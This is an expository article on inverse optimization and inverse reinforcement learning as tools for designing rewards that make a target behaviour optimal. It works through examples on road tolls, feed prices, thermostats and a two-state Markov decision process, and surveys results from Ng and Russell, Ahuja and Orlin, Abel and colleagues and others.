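# Inverse optimization methods for designing rewards that make desired behaviour optimal

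## What inverse optimization is and how it applies to rewards

Inverse optimization is a branch of operations research, the mathematics of planning and decision-making. In an ordinary optimization problem, called the forward problem, the objective (such as minimizing a cost) and the constraints are given, and the task is to find the best decision. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the inverse problem as taking decisions as the input and finding an objective (or sometimes constraints) that would make them optimal, exactly or approximately.

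Reward design poses the same problem for an artificial agent. Engineers steer the agent with a numerical reward, and they want a reward that makes the intended behaviour optimal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they often put significant effort into adjusting a reward until the optimal behaviour matches the task they intended. Inverse optimization replaces some of that adjustment with a calculation.

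### Which tolls make a route the cheapest?

Suppose a tanker driver carries chemicals from a port to a refinery and always takes the cheapest route. The road from the port to the town costs 4 and the road from the town to the refinery costs 6, so the trip through the town costs 10. A bypass that avoids the houses costs 5 from the port to a junction and 8 from the junction to the refinery, for a total of 13. A link road from the town to the junction costs 3, so a trip that uses it costs 4 + 3 + 8 = 15. Finding the cheapest route from these known costs is the forward problem, and the driver solves it by going through the town.

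The local council would prefer the tanker to take the bypass. It cannot give the driver orders, but it can charge tolls. Finding tolls that make the bypass the cheapest route is an inverse problem. If the bypass stays free, the tolls on the road into the town and the road from the town to the refinery must add up to at least 3. The council could charge 3 on either road, or 1.5 on each. At a total of exactly 3, both routes cost 13, and any higher total makes the bypass strictly cheaper.

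Taking the bypass is the council's target behaviour. The compatible set (the "inverse-feasible set" in operations research) contains every objective under which the target behaviour is optimal. It is infinite here, as it usually is. Chan and colleagues set out a full-scale version of the problem, with several hazardous materials and many origins and destinations. The authority first computes the lowest-risk traffic pattern, as if it chose the trucks' routes itself, and then computes the smallest total toll that makes this pattern optimal for the carrier.

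### Linear programmes and certificates

The council can compare three routes by hand. A real network has far too many routes for that, so inverse optimization uses a short proof of optimality called a dual certificate.

With the toll of 3 between the town and the refinery, we can prove that no route is cheaper than the bypass without listing the routes. We assign a number to each place: 0 to the port, 4 to the town, 5 to the junction and 13 to the refinery. Five checks show that the number never rises along a road by more than the road costs, so every route from the port to the refinery costs at least 13. On the two bypass roads the rise equals the cost, so the bypass costs 13. Without the toll the proof fails, because the number still rises by 9 between the town and the refinery, but that road costs only 6.

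Every linear programme with an optimal solution has a certificate of this kind. A linear programme is an optimization problem in which the cost and the constraints are all linear in the decision. Route choice is an example: the decision is how much traffic to send along each road, the cost is a sum over roads, and at each junction as much traffic must leave as arrives. In general form the problem is to minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, where x is the decision and c the list of costs. A certificate is a list λ of non-negative weights, one for each constraint, with Aᵀλ = c. For any permitted x,

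c·x = λ·(Ax) ≥ λ·b,

so no decision can cost less than λ·b, and a decision that costs exactly λ·b is optimal.

The forward problem fixes the objective vector c and solves for the decision x, whereas the inverse problem fixes x and treats c and the multipliers λ as unknowns. Because the optimality conditions are linear in c and λ when x is fixed, ordinary linear programming software can search the full set of objectives that make x optimal.

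### From earthquakes to linear programmes

Geophysicists seem to have been the first to study inverse optimization, in the 1970s, according to *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (Buchheim and Duer, 2025). Operations researchers began studying it about two decades later. In the survey *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization* (2004), Heuberger credits Burton and Toint with the first work on inverse shortest paths, *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (1992).

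Burton and Toint had in mind road planners, who estimate what each road costs a driver in time or money. Drivers weigh things differently and take routes that the estimates do not predict. Burton and Toint proposed changing the estimated costs as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, until the observed routes became the shortest. Their other application was to earthquake waves, where the unknown costs are the times the waves take to cross each block of rock. Burton and Toint wrote one inequality for each rival path. Since the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, their algorithm adds an inequality only when the current costs violate it.

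Buchheim and Duer date the extension from paths to general linear programmes to 1996, and Heuberger credits Zhang and Liu with making it first. The best-known treatment is Ahuja and Orlin's *Inverse Optimization* (2001). They start from a cost vector c and a feasible decision, and look for a new cost vector d, as close to c as possible, under which the decision is optimal. If closeness is measured by the total change or the largest single change, with optional weights on each cost, the inverse of a linear programme is also a linear programme.

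Ahuja and Orlin also proved, more generally, that if a forward problem with linear costs can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size), so can its inverse. Their proof uses the forward solver to test candidate cost vectors. For each candidate, the solver either confirms that the target decision is a best one or returns a better decision, which identifies an inequality the candidate violates. The result can fail when costs are not linear. Heuberger cites the problem of placing a facility to minimize the longest distance to any customer. The forward problem is easy, but the inverse is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

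### Agents that act over time

An agent that acts over time makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent's forward problem is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

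In a two-state example small enough to work by hand, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state, nothing is random, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | move | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | move | 1 | 0 |

An agent that stays in state 1 for ever collects 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. One that stays in state 2 collects 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6. These totals are the values of the two states under the policy "always stay". To see whether the agent could do better, one computes the Q-function, which gives the worth of taking an action now and following the policy afterwards:

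Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and the sum runs over all the states that might come next. Moving out of state 1 is worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, against 8 for staying. Moving out of state 2 is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, against 6 for staying. The agent prefers to stay where it is, in either state.

The designer instead wants the agent to move from state 1 to state 2 and stay there. The target policy is therefore "move in state 1, stay in state 2". Under the present reward, an agent that starts in state 1 gets only 3 from this policy and would give up 8 to follow it. The task is to find the rewards that would make the target policy the best one from both states.

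The occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times a policy visits each state-action pair, connects this question to the tanker. If the agent starts in state 1 and always stays, its visits to (1, stay) count as 1 now, 0.5 at the next step, 0.25 at the step after, and so on, for a total of 2 discounted visits. Under the target policy, it makes 1 visit to (1, move) and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted visit to (2, stay). Multiplying these visits by the rewards gives the totals already found, 2 × 4 = 8 for staying and 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 for the target policy.

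Long-run reward is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, as the cost of a trip is linear in the traffic on each road. Occupancies also have to balance at each state, as traffic does at a junction, except that discounting removes a share at every step. So the forward problem of an MDP is a linear programme. The values of the states correspond to the numbers written at the port, the town and the refinery, and can be used to certify that a policy is optimal. Chan and colleagues use this structure to state the inverse problem for an MDP, with both the rewards and the values as unknowns.

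### Two literatures, one set of constraints

Computer scientists have a separate line of work on the inverse problem. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace it back to 1964, when Kalman posed an inverse problem for optimal control and solved it for systems with a single input. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first formulation for MDPs in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour in an MDP. Ng and Russell characterized every reward for which a given policy is optimal, which is the compatible set. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy, so they offered heuristics for choosing one reward from it by linear programming.

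Ten years later, Erkin and colleagues, working in operations research, used inverse optimization to estimate rewards in an MDP. Chan and colleagues compare a variant of Ng and Russell's programme with the inverse MDP and note that the constraints are equivalent. The two programmes differ in their objectives. Erkin and colleagues looked for the reward closest to a prior estimate, while Ng and Russell looked for one that separates the observed actions from the next best ones as widely as possible, with a penalty on large rewards.

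Two groups had thus written down the same constraints while taking little notice of each other. Chan and colleagues say that IRL developed alongside inverse optimization "with limited cross-pollination". The methods have since diverged further. IRL now relies on machine learning, and in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) identify a probabilistic formulation of IRL as the most popular, though the taxonomy *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies IRL as part of inverse optimization.

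The separation between IRL and operations research probably makes reward design harder. IRL has the right setting, agents acting over time, but it was developed to infer what an observed agent wants. Operations researchers have long worked on tolls and other incentives, though mostly for one-off decisions.

### Design and estimation

Chan and colleagues sort most applications of inverse optimization into two kinds. In design applications, someone sets prices or incentives to bring about a decision. Besides tolls, their examples include carbon taxes and subsidies that lead an electricity generator to invest in renewable capacity, and payments within an alliance of freight carriers that make the best joint plan attractive to each member. In estimation applications, someone observes decisions and tries to infer the objective behind them. For example, the Swedish forest industry has a system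 that recommends routes to long-haul truck drivers. Its developers collected routes that drivers preferred, then found which weights on fuel, road quality, safety and other factors best explained those routes.

The chemical tanker and timber truck problems lead to nearly the same mathematics, but the weights in the forestry system are a hypothesis about the drivers and can be false. A toll changes what drivers pay instead of describing the drivers, so it can only fail to work or cost more than necessary. Burton and Toint's road problem is an estimation problem, although a toll authority could use its formula equally well.

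The kind of problem also determines whether it is useful to have many compatible objectives. The council benefits when many tolls work, because it can pick the cheapest or the easiest to collect. Somebody who wants to know what drivers care about is worse off, because many different objectives explain the same routes. A designer also chooses the target behaviour and can require it to be exactly optimal, provided that some available objective makes it so. An analyst has to work with observed behaviour, including measurement errors and inconsistent choices, and often has to settle for an objective that makes the observations nearly optimal.

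One weakness of design is that it assumes the forward problem is known. Chan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for the applications they review. If the tanker firm minds delay more than the council thinks, and the bypass is slow, a toll of 3 will not change any truck's route. In the two-state example, the designer knows the agent's rewards (4, 3, 0 and 0), the discount factor and where each action leads. An observer who only watched another agent move from 1 to 2 and stay there would have the same inequalities to work with, but would not start with this information.

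Designing rewards for artificial agents is mostly like setting tolls, since the engineer writes the reward and doesn't have to correctly infer one the agent already has. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) makes a similar distinction about learning from an expert's example. Parr suggests that this approach makes sense when the goal is a behaviour, but less obviously so in finance, where costs and rewards are "grounded in real things".

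The distinction between recovering a reward and designing one is less clear when the designer's only description of the target is a set of demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm for that case, which uses IRL to try to recover an expert's unknown reward. The algorithm may never find that reward, but the paper proves that the resulting policy still performs close to the expert's level as measured by the expert's true reward. This is enough for an engineer who wants a machine to drive as the expert does on the same roads. It is not enough if the engineer wants to use the recovered reward in a different machine on different roads, because a wrong reward may lead to different driving there.

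## Writing down every reward that makes a target behaviour optimal

An objective belongs to the compatible set if the target does at least as well under it as every alternative. A designer could write one inequality for each alternative, as Burton and Toint did for rival paths, but the list soon becomes unmanageable. An MDP with 20 states and 3 actions has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, policies that pick one action in each state. The practical method is to solve for the objective and a certificate of the target's optimality together, as in the toll example.

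### Linear problems

Suppose a farmer buys grain and beans for animal feed. A sack of grain contains 1 unit of protein and 3 of energy, and a sack of beans contains 2 of protein and 1 of energy. The animals need at least 4 units of protein and 7 of energy. The farmer can buy part of a sack, and buys the cheapest mix that meets these needs. An official who controls the prices wants the farmer to buy 2 sacks of grain and 1 of beans.

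If grain costs c₁ and beans cost c₂, the farmer's forward problem is to minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ subject to

x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 (protein),
3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7 (energy),
x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

This has the general form from the previous section: minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b. Write x̂ for the target. A certificate that x̂ is optimal is a list of weights λ, one for each constraint, that meets two conditions:

- **Dual feasibility:** Aᵀλ = c and λ ≥ 0.
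- **Complementary slackness:** λ·(Ax̂ − b) = 0.

Complementary slackness, which Buchheim and Duer trace to George Dantzig's work in the late 1940s, means that a constraint can have a positive weight only if the target meets it exactly. No term in the sum λ·(Ax̂ − b) can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero.

To see why these conditions are the right ones, use Aᵀλ = c to rewrite the sum:

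λ·(Ax̂ − b) = c·x̂ − λ·b.

The right-hand side is the gap between the target's cost and the lower bound λ·b. The target is optimal exactly when some λ that meets the first condition makes this gap zero. An objective c is therefore compatible exactly when some λ satisfies both conditions.

The same identity gives the strong-duality form of the test, which replaces complementary slackness with c·x̂ = λ·b. Chan and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent when the target must be exactly optimal, but can lead to different measures of error when the examples are noisy.

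In the feed problem, the target provides exactly 4 units of protein and 7 of energy, so both of those constraints can have positive weights. The farmer buys more than zero of each feed, so the constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 have slack and their weights are zero. Dual feasibility then becomes

c₁ = λ₁ + 3λ₂ and c₂ = 2λ₁ + λ₂.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ can be read as the prices of a unit of protein and a unit of energy, so that each sack costs as much as the nutrients in it. Solving for them gives λ₁ = (3c₂ − c₁)/5 and λ₂ = (2c₁ − c₂)/5. Neither can be negative, so the target is optimal exactly when c₁ ≤ 3c₂ and c₂ ≤ 2c₁, which means a sack of grain must cost at least half as much as a sack of beans and at most three times as much. If grain costs 4 and beans cost 1, the target costs 9, and the farmer can do better by buying 7 sacks of beans for 7.

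### The cone of compatible costs

Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, derive the general rule in the same way. They take the dual of the forward problem, replace the known costs with unknown ones and drop the weight of every constraint that has slack at the target. The compatible costs are then all the vectors

d = Σ λᵢaᵢ, with λᵢ ≥ 0,

where aᵢ is the i-th row of A and the sum runs over the active constraints, which are those the target meets exactly.

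Each aᵢ is a normal vector, perpendicular to the boundary of its constraint and pointing towards the permitted side. The non-negative combinations of a set of vectors form a cone, so the compatible set is the cone spanned by the normals of the active constraints. In the feed problem, the normals are (1, 2) for protein and (3, 1) for energy. They form the two edges of a wedge when drawn as arrows from the origin, and every price pair in the wedge makes the target optimal.

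Doubling a compatible objective or adding two together gives another compatible objective. The zero objective is always compatible too, because it gives every decision the same value, so every decision is optimal.

The width of the cone depends on where the target lies. The official's target is at a corner of the permitted region, where two boundaries meet, so the prices can vary widely. A mix of 3 sacks of grain and half a sack of beans provides exactly enough protein and more than enough energy. It is optimal only when the prices are a multiple of (1, 2), so that beans cost exactly twice as much as grain, and even then other mixes are equally cheap. A mix with more than enough of both protein and energy is optimal only if both feeds are free.

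Ahuja and Orlin also connect the cone to stability analysis, which takes an objective that makes the target optimal and finds how far its costs can change before the target stops being optimal. This distance is the radius of the largest ball around the current costs that fits inside the cone. A designer who is unsure of an agent's exact costs or rewards could use this radius to judge how much error a proposed objective can tolerate.

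### Convex problems

Many objectives are curved. A thermostat might weigh discomfort, which grows with the square of the distance from 22 degrees, against energy use, modelled as the square of the distance from 16 degrees. Its forward problem is to choose the temperature x that minimizes

w₁(x − 22)² + w₂(x − 16)².

Suppose we want it to choose 18 degrees. A smooth curve has zero slope at its minimum. The slope at 18 is 2w₁(18 − 22) + 2w₂(18 − 16) = −8w₁ + 4w₂, so the compatible weights are those with w₂ = 2w₁.

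If a rule forbids room temperatures below 18 degrees, the thermostat will also choose 18 when its unconstrained optimum is colder. The condition becomes −8w₁ + 4w₂ = λ for some λ ≥ 0, which is equivalent to w₂ ≥ 2w₁. As in the feed problem, an active constraint enlarges the compatible set.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions generalize this calculation. Let the forward problem be to minimize f(x, θ) subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for each j, where f and the gⱼ are smooth and convex in x, and θ contains the unknown parameters of the objective. The target x̂ must satisfy the constraints, and there must be multipliers λⱼ ≥ 0 with

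∇f(x̂, θ) + Σ λⱼ∇gⱼ(x̂) = 0,
λⱼgⱼ(x̂) = 0 for every j.

The gradient ∇f lists the slope of f in each coordinate direction. The first line means that the active constraints exactly balance the objective's pull away from the target. The second line is complementary slackness. For convex problems, these conditions guarantee that x̂ is optimal. They also hold at every optimal decision if at least one decision satisfies all the constraints strictly.

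If the objective is a weighted sum of known functions, f(x, θ) = Σ θₖfₖ(x), the conditions are linear equations in θ and λ because the target x̂ is fixed. The objective's gradient at the target is Σ θₖ∇fₖ(x̂), and the designer can compute each ∇fₖ(x̂), ∇gⱼ(x̂) and gⱼ(x̂) in advance. The weights also have to keep the objective convex, because otherwise the slope could be zero at a maximum. Non-negative weights on convex functions keep it convex.

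As Chan and colleagues report, Iyengar and Kang (2005) extended this method to conic constraints, which require a list of quantities to lie inside a given cone. For example, a limit on a drone's speed restricts the length of its velocity vector, not each component separately. They showed that if only the objective is unknown, and some decision lies strictly inside the cone, the inverse of a conic problem is also a conic problem. This inverse problem is convex whenever the gradient of the objective is linear in θ, apart from a constant. The multipliers must lie in the dual cone, which is the same as the original cone in the most common cases, and the sum Σ λⱼgⱼ(x̂) must be zero. For ordinary inequalities this forces each term to be zero, but with other cones positive and negative terms can cancel.

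These results depend on the constraints being known. If A is also unknown, Aᵀλ is a product of two unknowns, and the inverse problem is no longer linear. Chan and Kaw (2020) solved this problem for linear programmes with known costs. Chan and colleagues explain that an optimal decision must lie on a boundary, so it is enough to move the nearest boundary until it passes through the target. Forward problems with integer decisions are also difficult, because they have no comparably short certificate.

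### Markov decision processes

For an agent that acts over time, the certificate is a list of numbers v, one for each state, satisfying

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

No policy can earn more than v(s) from state s. Under any policy, v(s) is at least the reward from the first step plus the discounted v of the next state. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that v(s) is at least the total discounted reward so far plus a remainder, which discounting shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

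The smallest numbers that satisfy all the inequalities are the values of the states under an optimal policy. We can therefore find them by minimizing Σ v(s) subject to the inequalities, which is the Bellman linear programme. Its dual variables are occupancies, one for each state-action pair. By complementary slackness, the inequality for any action that an optimal policy uses holds with equality.

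To get the inverse problem, fix the target policy π and treat the rewards as unknown:

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′) for every state s,
v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and every other action a.

The equations make v the value of the target policy, and the inequalities ensure that no other action is better. Both are linear in r and v. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are 20 equations and 40 inequalities, which replace the 3.5 billion comparisons between policies.

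Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, applied this inverse MDP to patients deciding when to accept a liver from a living donor. The states were levels of the MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease, and the rewards were quality-adjusted life expectancies. The researchers used unadjusted life expectancy as a starting estimate, then looked for adjusted rewards that would make the patient's decision optimal.

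Erkin and colleagues reported results for a patient who had the transplant earlier than was optimal under the unadjusted rewards. The method left the rewards after the transplant unchanged and lowered those before it. They suggested that the patient might value life with the disease less, might want to get the decision over with, or both, but the calculation could not distinguish between these explanations.

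### The two-state example

In the two-state example, a, b, c and d now stand for the rewards instead of costs and constraints. The target policy is to move in state 1 and stay in state 2, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| State and action | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | a | v₁ ≥ a + 0.5v₁ |
| 1, move (target) | b | v₁ = b + 0.5v₂ |
| 2, stay (target) | c | v₂ = c + 0.5v₂ |
| 2, move | d | v₂ ≥ d + 0.5v₁ |

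The equations give v₂ = 2c and v₁ = b + c. Substituting these values into the inequalities gives

b + c ≥ 2a,
3c ≥ 2d + b.

The target policy is optimal from both states exactly when both inequalities hold. The left side of b + c ≥ 2a is what the agent earns by moving to state 2 and staying there, and the right side is what it earns by staying in state 1 forever. The inequality 3c ≥ 2d + b means that the agent, once in state 2, cannot earn more by leaving.

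The original rewards were a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 0. They satisfy 3c ≥ 2d + b, since 9 ≥ 0, but they fail b + c ≥ 2a by 5, since b + c is 3 and 2a is 8.

Raising b, the reward for the desired move, to at least 5 is enough to get the agent out of state 1. But b also appears on the right side of 3c ≥ 2d + b, so it must not exceed 9. If b were 10, the agent would do best to move to state 2, return to state 1 for no reward, and collect the 10 again. Checking only the action we want to encourage would miss this problem.

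The conditions can also be turned into a recipe for producing compatible rewards. Write k(s, a) for the amount by which the left side of each inequality exceeds the right, and rearrange:

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − k(s, a).

A reward is compatible exactly when it can be produced by choosing any numbers for v, setting k to zero for the target actions and choosing any non-negative k for the others. For example, v₁ = 8, v₂ = 6 and a k of 1 for each unwanted action give a = 3, b = 5, c = 3 and d = 1. Each k is the long-run loss from taking that action once and then returning to the target policy, so here the target action beats the alternative by 1 in each state.

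### Ng and Russell's inequality

Ng and Russell described the compatible set without using v as an unknown. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, so it can be written as a vector R with one entry per state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the target policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. The values of the target policy satisfy

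V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is less than 1. It equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, and its entries are the discounted numbers of visits to each state from each starting state.

The target policy is optimal if, in every state, its action is at least as good as any other action a:

R + γP_πV ≥ R + γP_aV.

The agent receives R whichever action it takes, so R cancels. Dividing by γ (assumed to be above zero) and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's inequality, which must hold for every action a:

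(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

When rewards depend only on the state, the condition above describes the same set of rewards as the inverse MDP. The inverse MDP's equations determine v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and substituting this into its inequalities gives the condition. The inverse MDP has extra unknowns, but it requires no matrix inversion, and each constraint involves only one state and the states that can follow it.

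In the two-state example, a reward that depends only on the state has a = b = R₁ and c = d = R₂, so the values are V₁ = R₁ + R₂ and V₂ = 2R₂. The inequality for "stay" in state 1 is V₂ − V₁ ≥ 0, which simplifies to R₂ ≥ R₁. The inequality for "move" in state 2 simplifies to the same condition. Substituting these rewards into b + c ≥ 2a and 3c ≥ 2d + b also gives R₂ ≥ R₁.

If rewards depend on the action as well, they no longer cancel. Let r_π be the vector of rewards for the target actions and r_a the vector for action a. The condition becomes

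r_π − r_a + γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r_π ≥ 0.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state therefore selects a slice of the full cone. Engineers often restrict the reward in a similar way, by making it a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* formulates IRL with conditions that are linear in these weights and the values, so the same software can search for both.

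Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, used Ng and Russell's inequality to find payments that would make an agent follow a chosen policy. They applied it to the sum of the agent's own reward and the payments, and replaced the zero with a small positive number so that the agent would strictly prefer that policy.

### Optimal from where?

All the conditions for MDPs so far make the target policy optimal from every state. Sometimes a designer only needs it to be optimal from the agent's starting state, and more rewards may then qualify.

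In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe this larger set in terms of occupancy measures. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like the permitted region in the feed problem. Long-run reward is linear in occupancy, so a reward is a direction in this space, and an optimal policy has an occupancy measure as far as possible in that direction. The compatible rewards form the normal cone at the target's occupancy measure, which is the set of directions in which no other point of the polytope lies further out. This is the cone from the feed problem with the signs reversed, because the agent maximizes reward whereas the farmer minimized cost.

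Kim and colleagues also give a strong-duality version. A reward is compatible if some v satisfies all the Bellman inequalities and its average over the starting states equals the target policy's total reward. They then consider only rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1, to fix the set's scale. This loses nothing essential, because adding the same constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that the set is unbounded without such a restriction.

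Lazzati and Metelli also show how the larger set relates to the state-by-state conditions. For a fixed starting state, the target's action has to be best only in the states that the target policy can reach. When comparing that action with the alternatives, one must assume that an agent that leaves the target's path acts optimally from then on.

In the two-state example, an agent that starts in state 1 and follows the target policy visits both states, so the two inequalities are unchanged. If it starts in state 2, it stays there, and the conditions become 2c ≥ a + d, which rules out going to state 1 and remaining there, and 3c ≥ 2d + b, which rules out going there and coming back. The original rewards satisfy both, since 6 ≥ 4 and 9 ≥ 0. These rewards already keep an agent in state 2 if it starts there, but if an accident puts it in state 1, it will stay there. A designer who expects accidents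 should require the target policy to be optimal from every state.

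## Checking that the target can be made optimal

A reward of zero everywhere makes any target optimal, but it gives the agent no reason to choose the target over any other policy.

A more useful test is whether the target policy is strictly inducible, meaning that some permitted reward makes the policy's action in every state worth more than any other action there. For the two-state example, the conditions become b + c > 2a and 3c > 2d + b.

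Linear programming software cannot handle strict inequalities, so Zhang and Parkes required an advantage of at least some small positive number ε. If rewards are unbounded, the choice of ε does not matter, because scaling up the rewards can raise any positive advantage to at least ε. If rewards are bounded and the test fails at one value of ε, a smaller value might still work. The designer can check this by treating ε as a variable and maximizing it. The target is strictly inducible if the maximum is above zero.

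### The answer depends on the permitted rewards

If the designer can reward each action in each state separately, every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state) is strictly inducible. The designer sets the reward to 1 for the target action in each state and 0 for any other. An agent that follows the target policy gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that deviates gets 0 for that step. In the two-state example, this means b = c = 1 and a = d = 0. The target policy is worth 2 from either state, and deviating once reduces the agent's total by 1. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a similar construction, with 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one.

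This reward only restates the policy, so the designer must already know the right action in every state. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) object to defining goals as policies because this leaves the agent with nothing to work out. The objection is weaker when the designer knows what the agent should do but cannot impose it, as with the tanker driver.

Rewards that depend only on the state are more limited. Suppose the designer gives a reward of R₁ in state 1 and R₂ in state 2, and wants the agent to stay wherever it is. Staying forever is worth 2R₁ in state 1 and 2R₂ in state 2. The agent will stay in state 1 only if R₁ ≥ R₂, and in state 2 only if R₂ ≥ R₁. The rewards must therefore be equal, but then every policy has the same value. Zhang and Parkes give this as an example of a policy that no state-only reward can strictly induce. Any R₂ above R₁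 does strictly induce the original target.

Often a designer can add rewards in only a few places. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a network defender who plants decoys to mislead an attacker. In one of their grid-world examples, two routes pass through the same decoy and end at the same goal, so no choice of rewards can make either route the only optimal one. Both routes are acceptable to the defender because the attacker reaches the decoy either way. When several policies are acceptable, strict inducibility can therefore be a stronger requirement than the designer needs.

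In another of their examples, a tie can harm the defender. The attacker can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the defender has a budget of 1 for placing a decoy reward on the way to the lesser goal. If the defender uses the whole budget, both routes are worth 3 and the attacker may take either. With a smaller decoy, the attacker still chooses the greater goal. Wu and colleagues proved that the defender can avoid depending on how the attacker breaks ties if the best result under favourable tie-breaking can be achieved without using the whole budget.

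### Randomized policies

A designer might want a patrol robot to be unpredictable, turning left half the time and right half the time. In an ordinary MDP, this policy cannot be the only optimal one. The random turn's value is the average of the values of turning left and turning right, and an average cannot exceed both. If the random policy is optimal, the two turns must be equally good, so always turning left is optimal too. Skalse and Abate give another example, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

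Entropy regularization changes the forward problem by adding λ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities to the reward at each step. Here λ is a positive number, and entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With this term, the optimal policy is unique and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q includes future entropy bonuses.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that any policy π that gives every action a positive probability is the regularized optimum for some reward. The designer can choose any state values v and set

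r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + λ log π(a | s).

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for the full set of compatible rewards, which is the recipe from the previous section with k(s, a) = −λ log π(a | s). If the robot should turn left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, then setting λ = 1 and every v = 0 gives a reward of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for left and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for right. With entropy regularization, even the zero reward has a unique optimal policy, which chooses all actions with equal probability.

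The drawback is that deterministic targets are no longer exactly optimal. As *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, entropy regularization forces the optimal policy to give every action some probability, so the designer can make mistakes rare but cannot eliminate them. With two actions and λ = 1, if the target action is worth 5 more than the other, the agent still picks the other about 0.7% of the time.

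### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, meaning one that depends on the current step and not on earlier history. They thought that naming one optimal policy was too thin a description of a task, because it does not distinguish between bad policies, such as standing still and walking into a fire. They considered three richer descriptions:

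- **A set of acceptable policies:** all of them must be optimal, and every other policy must be worse.
- **A partial ordering of policies:** the designer ranks some policies above others and may leave the rest unranked.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories:** the designer ranks sequences of states and actions, for example by whether the agent reaches a goal safely within thirty steps.

For each description, Abel and colleagues proved that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the acceptable policies are always north, south, east or west. If all four are optimal, every direction is optimal in every square, so a policy that changes direction between squares is also optimal, even though it is not acceptable.

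Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted rewards it earns in the first state by using action 1 or action 2, and let y₁ and y₂ be the same for the second state. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. The two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat the unacceptable ones.

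Abel and colleagues also gave polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first lists the "fringe", every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It then solves a linear programme that makes ε as large as possible while all acceptable policies earn the same and each fringe policy earns at least ε less. With one target policy, 20 states and 3 actions, the fringe has 40 policies, which matches the 40 inequalities of the inverse MDP.

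It is enough to consider the fringe because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without losing value at any step. If the starting policy is unacceptable, this sequence of policies must pass through the fringe before it enters the acceptable set. The fringe policy it reaches is at least as good as the starting policy, and the acceptable policies are better still.

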